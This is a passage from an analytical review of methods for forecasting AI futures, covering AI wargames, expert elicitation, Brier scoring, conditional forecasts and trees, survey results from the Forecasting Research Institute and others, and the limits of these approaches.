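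The need for repetition is the most time-consuming problem. Each game follows one path from its opening situation, and a different group or roll of the dice might lead to another. Five drivers that can each be high or low give 32 possible openings. Playing each opening ten times at the length of Intelligence Rising would take about 1,500 hours, more than seven times the total for all 43 games of Intelligence Rising.

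Green's method can be used to study one interaction with fewer resources. The outcome in AI 2027 depends on whether a company pauses when it finds warning signs in its own AI and a rival is close behind. Researchers could write a one-hour role-play about that decision, with strong or weak warning signs and a rival two months or two years behind. Running each of the four versions with ten groups would take 40 hours. The results would show whether the rival's distance changes how people respond to the warning signs, although students might take more risks with an imaginary company than managers would with a real one.

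Stories that players already know also influence how they play. Many people who now play games about AI have probably read AI 2027, which drew on earlier games. If they then act out a story with a secretive AI and a race between two countries, their game is not independent evidence for that plot. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that their players knew more about AI risk as the years passed, and that this tended to focus the games on races and the difficulty of cooperation. Before ChatGPT came out, players were especially likely to spend the first turns on privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms.

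Intelligence Rising's designers reply that they built the game mainly to teach. They think players become more humble about strategy after playing an actor whose plans fail because of other people's choices, and they are studying this effect with surveys and interviews. They also want teams in other parts of the world to design and run their own AI games so that researchers can compare the results.

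## Expert probabilities and conditional forecasts

A wargame shows what one group of players did, but not how likely anyone is to do the same in reality. Structured elicitation is a way to get these probabilities from experts. Many of its rules come from the Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer and other RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, before Helmer worked on cross-impact analysis.

Researchers first write questions precise enough that someone who could see the future could answer them without clarification. "Will AI transform the economy?" fails this test, while "Will American GDP grow by more than 4% in 2030?" passes. Each expert then answers alone, so that a senior or confident colleague cannot sway the others. Next, the researchers circulate the answers and reasons, usually without names, and the experts may revise their estimates. Finally, the researchers combine the estimates,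 often by taking the median.

Suppose five experts put the chance of an event at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 90%. The median is 20%, and it would still be 20% if the last expert had said 31%. An expert with an unusual view can therefore change the median only by persuading the others, so it matters that the experts share their reasons.

Once events have happened, researchers can score the forecasts. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency used Brier scores in a large forecasting tournament. Its questions usually concerned events between a month and a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices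 from the Good Judgment Project*. Most of those now called superforecasters finished in the top 2% in one of those years.

### What separate forecasts leave out

Suppose a panel gives a 50% chance that AI displaces many office workers by 2035, and a 50% chance that governments greatly expand unemployment benefits by then. The chance that both happen could be anything from 0% to 50%. It is 50% if governments expand benefits exactly when many workers lose their jobs, and 0% if they expand benefits only when that doesn't happen. The chance of layoffs without extra benefits, which a government might worry about most, could also be anything from 0% to 50%.

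One conditional forecast determines both figures. If the experts think there is an 80% chance that governments would expand benefits after such layoffs, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and the chance of layoffs without extra benefits is 10%. If they say 20%, those chances become 10% and 40%.

A complete joint forecast for n yes-or-no drivers takes 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities. The first driver needs one, the second two (one for each state of the first), the third four, and so on, so six drivers need 63. GO-Science's six drivers, with five points on each scale, would need 15,624. Participants in one recent survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), already spent an average of eight hours completing it.

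A panel could forecast only the six drivers and their 15 pairs, 21 numbers in total, and assume that no combination of three matters in its own right. That assumption could miss cases like the southern California water plan, which failed mainly when three changes coincided.

Combining the answers to separate questions can also hide a link between events. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a 90% chance, another gives each a 10% chance, and both think the events are independent. Their average forecast is 50% for each event, and multiplying these averages gives a 25% chance of both. But the first expert puts the chance of both at 81% and the second at 1%, which averages to 41%. The events are linked in the panel's combined view because the experts disagree about something that affects both, such as how fast AI will improve.

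### Forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is a researcher, has done much of the recent work on forecasting AI. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and were rewarded for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI after months of discussion. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their record so far gives little reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risks.

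The institute now surveys a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the questions are about what would happen if AI progress by 2030 were slow or rapid. In the slow case AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

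The next table gives median forecasts. The first four rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the next two from the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, and the last from the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues.

| Forecast | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
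|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Share of American adults in the labour force in 2050 | 59.2% | 55.0% |

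A conditional forecast need not describe cause and effect. The experts also expected cybercrime losses in 2026 to be $25 billion if progress by 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Progress in 2030 cannot affect losses in 2026, but if AI is very advanced by 2030, it has probably been improving quickly since 2026, which could raise losses that year. Karger and colleagues give a similar warning about jobs, since worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too.

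The forecasts in the table vary only the pace of AI progress, so they show how much experts think it matters but not how its effect depends on anything else. The catastrophe forecasts illustrate the problem. With rapid progress, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI, which leaves about 5% for other causes. With slow progress, the typical expert attributes about 30% of the total risk to AI, so an AI risk of 2% implies a total of nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5% for other causes. These calculations are rough because medians do not add up exactly, but they suggest that faster AI progress would barely change the other risks. Yet some panelists argued that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, including those that begin elsewhere. For example, a war that starts over territory but kills far more people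 because of AI weapons would be hard to classify as either an AI catastrophe or a catastrophe from another cause.

One result does contain an interaction, because the forecast effect of AI on growth depends on how rich a country already is. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% recently, and developing economies by about 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025. Some panelists explained that AI could stop poorer countries from moving workers into more productive jobs, and that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich ones.

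The panelists describe other interactions only in their written reasons. Many doubted that new treatments would do much to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. This implies that a medical breakthrough would save more lives where clinics can deliver it. The institute could quantify this interaction by asking panelists to forecast deaths under rapid AI progress with and without a large increase in health spending.

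### Where experts disagree

Karger and colleagues wanted to know why experts disagree about the economic effects of AI. Economists may expect different amounts of progress, or may expect the same progress to have different effects. Asking about progress and its effects separately can distinguish these explanations.

The survey covered 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists gave slow progress by 2030 an average chance of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Their median forecast for American growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% a year overall, and 3.5% if progress is rapid. The AI specialists expected 5.3% in the rapid case.

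The researchers checked whether each person's conditional forecasts were consistent with their overall forecast, which should equal the average of the conditional forecasts weighted by the probability of each condition. They let people revise inconsistent answers, but the revisions made little difference to the totals.

Karger and colleagues concluded that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about the effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Scenarios that vary only AI capability would therefore leave out most of what divides these experts.

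Some of that disagreement may be about other drivers. The researchers told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. Each expert therefore had to imagine how fast adoption would be. Suppose two economists agree that rapid AI progress would bring 2.5% growth if adoption were slow and 6% if it were fast. One gives slow adoption an 80% chance and forecasts 3.2%, while the other gives fast adoption an 80% chance and forecasts 5.3%. They agree on how capability and adoption together affect growth, but because the question specifies only capability, they appear to disagree about AI's effect on growth.

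The survey did examine one such pair of drivers. Participants estimated how six policies would affect growth and the size of the labour force, first in general and then if AI progress is rapid. Comparing the two sets of estimates shows whether experts expect a policy such as worker retraining to work better or worse if AI is very capable. A similar question could use adoption as the second condition.

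### Joining forecasts to scenarios

Another Forecasting Research Institute method, the conditional tree, can combine several conditions. Forecasters start with a distant outcome, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, and look for nearer events that would change their estimate of its probability. Each event becomes a fork in the tree, and later forks depend on earlier ones.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks a strong AI treaty by 2030 has a 40% chance of happening and would lower the risk to 4%. The risk without a treaty must then be 14%, because 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 14% = 10%. The forecaster next considers whether AI will automate its own research, and gives this a 50% chance with or without a treaty.

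| | AI automates research | AI does not automate research | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| No treaty | 22% | 6% | 14% |

Automated research adds 2 percentage points to the risk with a treaty and 16 without one. To show this, the forecaster has to estimate the risk for all four combinations of treaty and automated research. Ending one branch of the tree at the treaty would save work but hide this interaction.

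In spring 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, combined scenarios and forecasts in a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI took off and in whether companies and countries cooperated or competed. They linked the speed of takeoff to whether one developer or many led the field. Experts listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, ranked them, and matched about twenty of the most important to possible American policies and agreements between companies. Mixed teams of experts and experienced forecasters then gave probabilities.

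In one forecast, the median probability that more than ten companies or governments would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% under one set of AI hardware policies and 68% under another. Being at the forefront meant using at least a tenth of the computing power that had gone into training the first transformative AI. The number of leading developers matters for cooperation because a few can reach an agreement more easily than many.

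The workshop had about 20 participants, but only five or six answered a typical question, so one forecaster could move the median a long way. If five forecasters said 40%, 48%, 51%, 68% and 75%, the median would be 51%. If the first forecaster said 80% instead, the median would be 68%. Metaculus warned that its forecasts had low to moderate resilience.

One team also wrote a detailed story in which governments pause AI development. In the story, terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians, the scandal brings countries together, and China accepts a treaty because it would otherwise lose access to AI chips. China is also at least five years behind, so it gives up little by stopping. The treaty depends on both the scandal and China's weakness, and separate probabilities for the two would not show how likely they are to occur together.

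*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposed a more systematic way to combine scenarios and forecasts. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quotes their view that scenarios are often too broad to be useful, while forecasts are too narrow. They suggested writing a cluster of short-range questions for each scenario, whose answers would show early on which scenario was unfolding.

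As an example, they arranged four RAND scenarios for China in 2050 by the strength of its economy and political leadership. For the scenario in which China was most successful, the questions included whether it would control a disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. One rising forecast would mean little, but if most rose together, American planners should reconsider their strategy without waiting for the events themselves.

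Scoblic and Tetlock wanted the questions in a cluster to be diverse so that each would add different evidence. Suppose three events are each three times as likely in one scenario as in another. If the events are independent within each scenario and all three happen, the odds shift by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If they all follow from a single cause, such as a burst of economic growth, and always happen together, the odds shift only by a factor of 3.

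A cluster also needs questions about combinations, because separate questions about growth and leadership track each axis of the grid on its own. If the danger comes from a strong economy under weak leaders, planners would also need a question about what such a government would do. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version of this approach on its Foretell platform. CSET's *Future Indices* describes choosing measurable quantities that bear on a larger scenario and combining forecasts about them.

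### Limits of the numbers

In a review for RAND published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues recommended using forecasts of advanced AI mainly to structure scenarios, and preparing for plausible, serious futures without first agreeing on their probabilities. They also wanted more conditional questions, arguing that officials learn little from a 20% chance of an event unless they know whether a particular decision would change it. They thought stories, including science fiction, may be especially useful for considering breaks from past trends, which trend-based methods cannot predict. Language models drafted most of the review, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

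Definitions account for some of the disagreement between forecasts. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task, and 2116 for an even chance that labour would be fully automated. A scenario writer could use either date for "human-level AI", and the resulting scenarios would be very different.

Even when a question is precise, readers can mistake a conditional median for an unconditional one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. The chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the figures imply that it reaches 50% around 2057.

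The institute has made a similar mistake. When it launched the panel, it asked members to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of AI progress, and it reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panelist who was sure that 30% of members would call progress rapid would answer 30%, even if they saw no chance that most members would. Titotal, the physicist who criticised the AI 2027 model, published an explanation of the error, and the institute corrected its report, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

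A precisely worded forecast question can also exclude the events that matter. In spring 2026 the experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

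Few long-range forecasts have resolved. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that in Tetlock's earlier experiments, accuracy fell as events became more distant, at a rate that depended on the subject. Some of his supplementary questions looked 50 or 100 years ahead, and nobody can score the last of them until 2097. AI forecasts can also become outdated within weeks. In the spring 2026 survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

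Conditional forecasts are even harder to check, because researchers can score them only if the condition comes true. A full tree for six yes-or-no drivers contains 63 probabilities, but events will follow only one path through it, so researchers can score only six of the probabilities. The other 57 include most of those that describe interactions between drivers.

The panels' members may also not be typical. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. They corrected for differences in the economists' experience and location, but could not correct for opinions that made people more willing to spend eight hours on it. They recruited superforecasters through existing connections, so the same people may well appear in several studies' panels.

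Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. This matters more than the size of the panel. If 339 experts make errors with a correlation of 0.3 between any two of them, their average is only about as reliable as that of three independent experts:

339 ÷ (1 + 338 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3

The correlation of 0.3 is invented, and nobody can measure the real one until many more forecasts have resolved.

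A familiar story is one possible source of shared error, and it can affect the questions as well as the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set of questions that the institute designed around the idea that AI will speed up AI research and cause an explosion in capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, describes a survey that helps to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". These are sensible ways to test that story, but experts' answers will reveal little about changes it leaves out. Researchers could ask panelists to propose questions before showing them any, then compare the proposals of those who have and have not read AI 2027.
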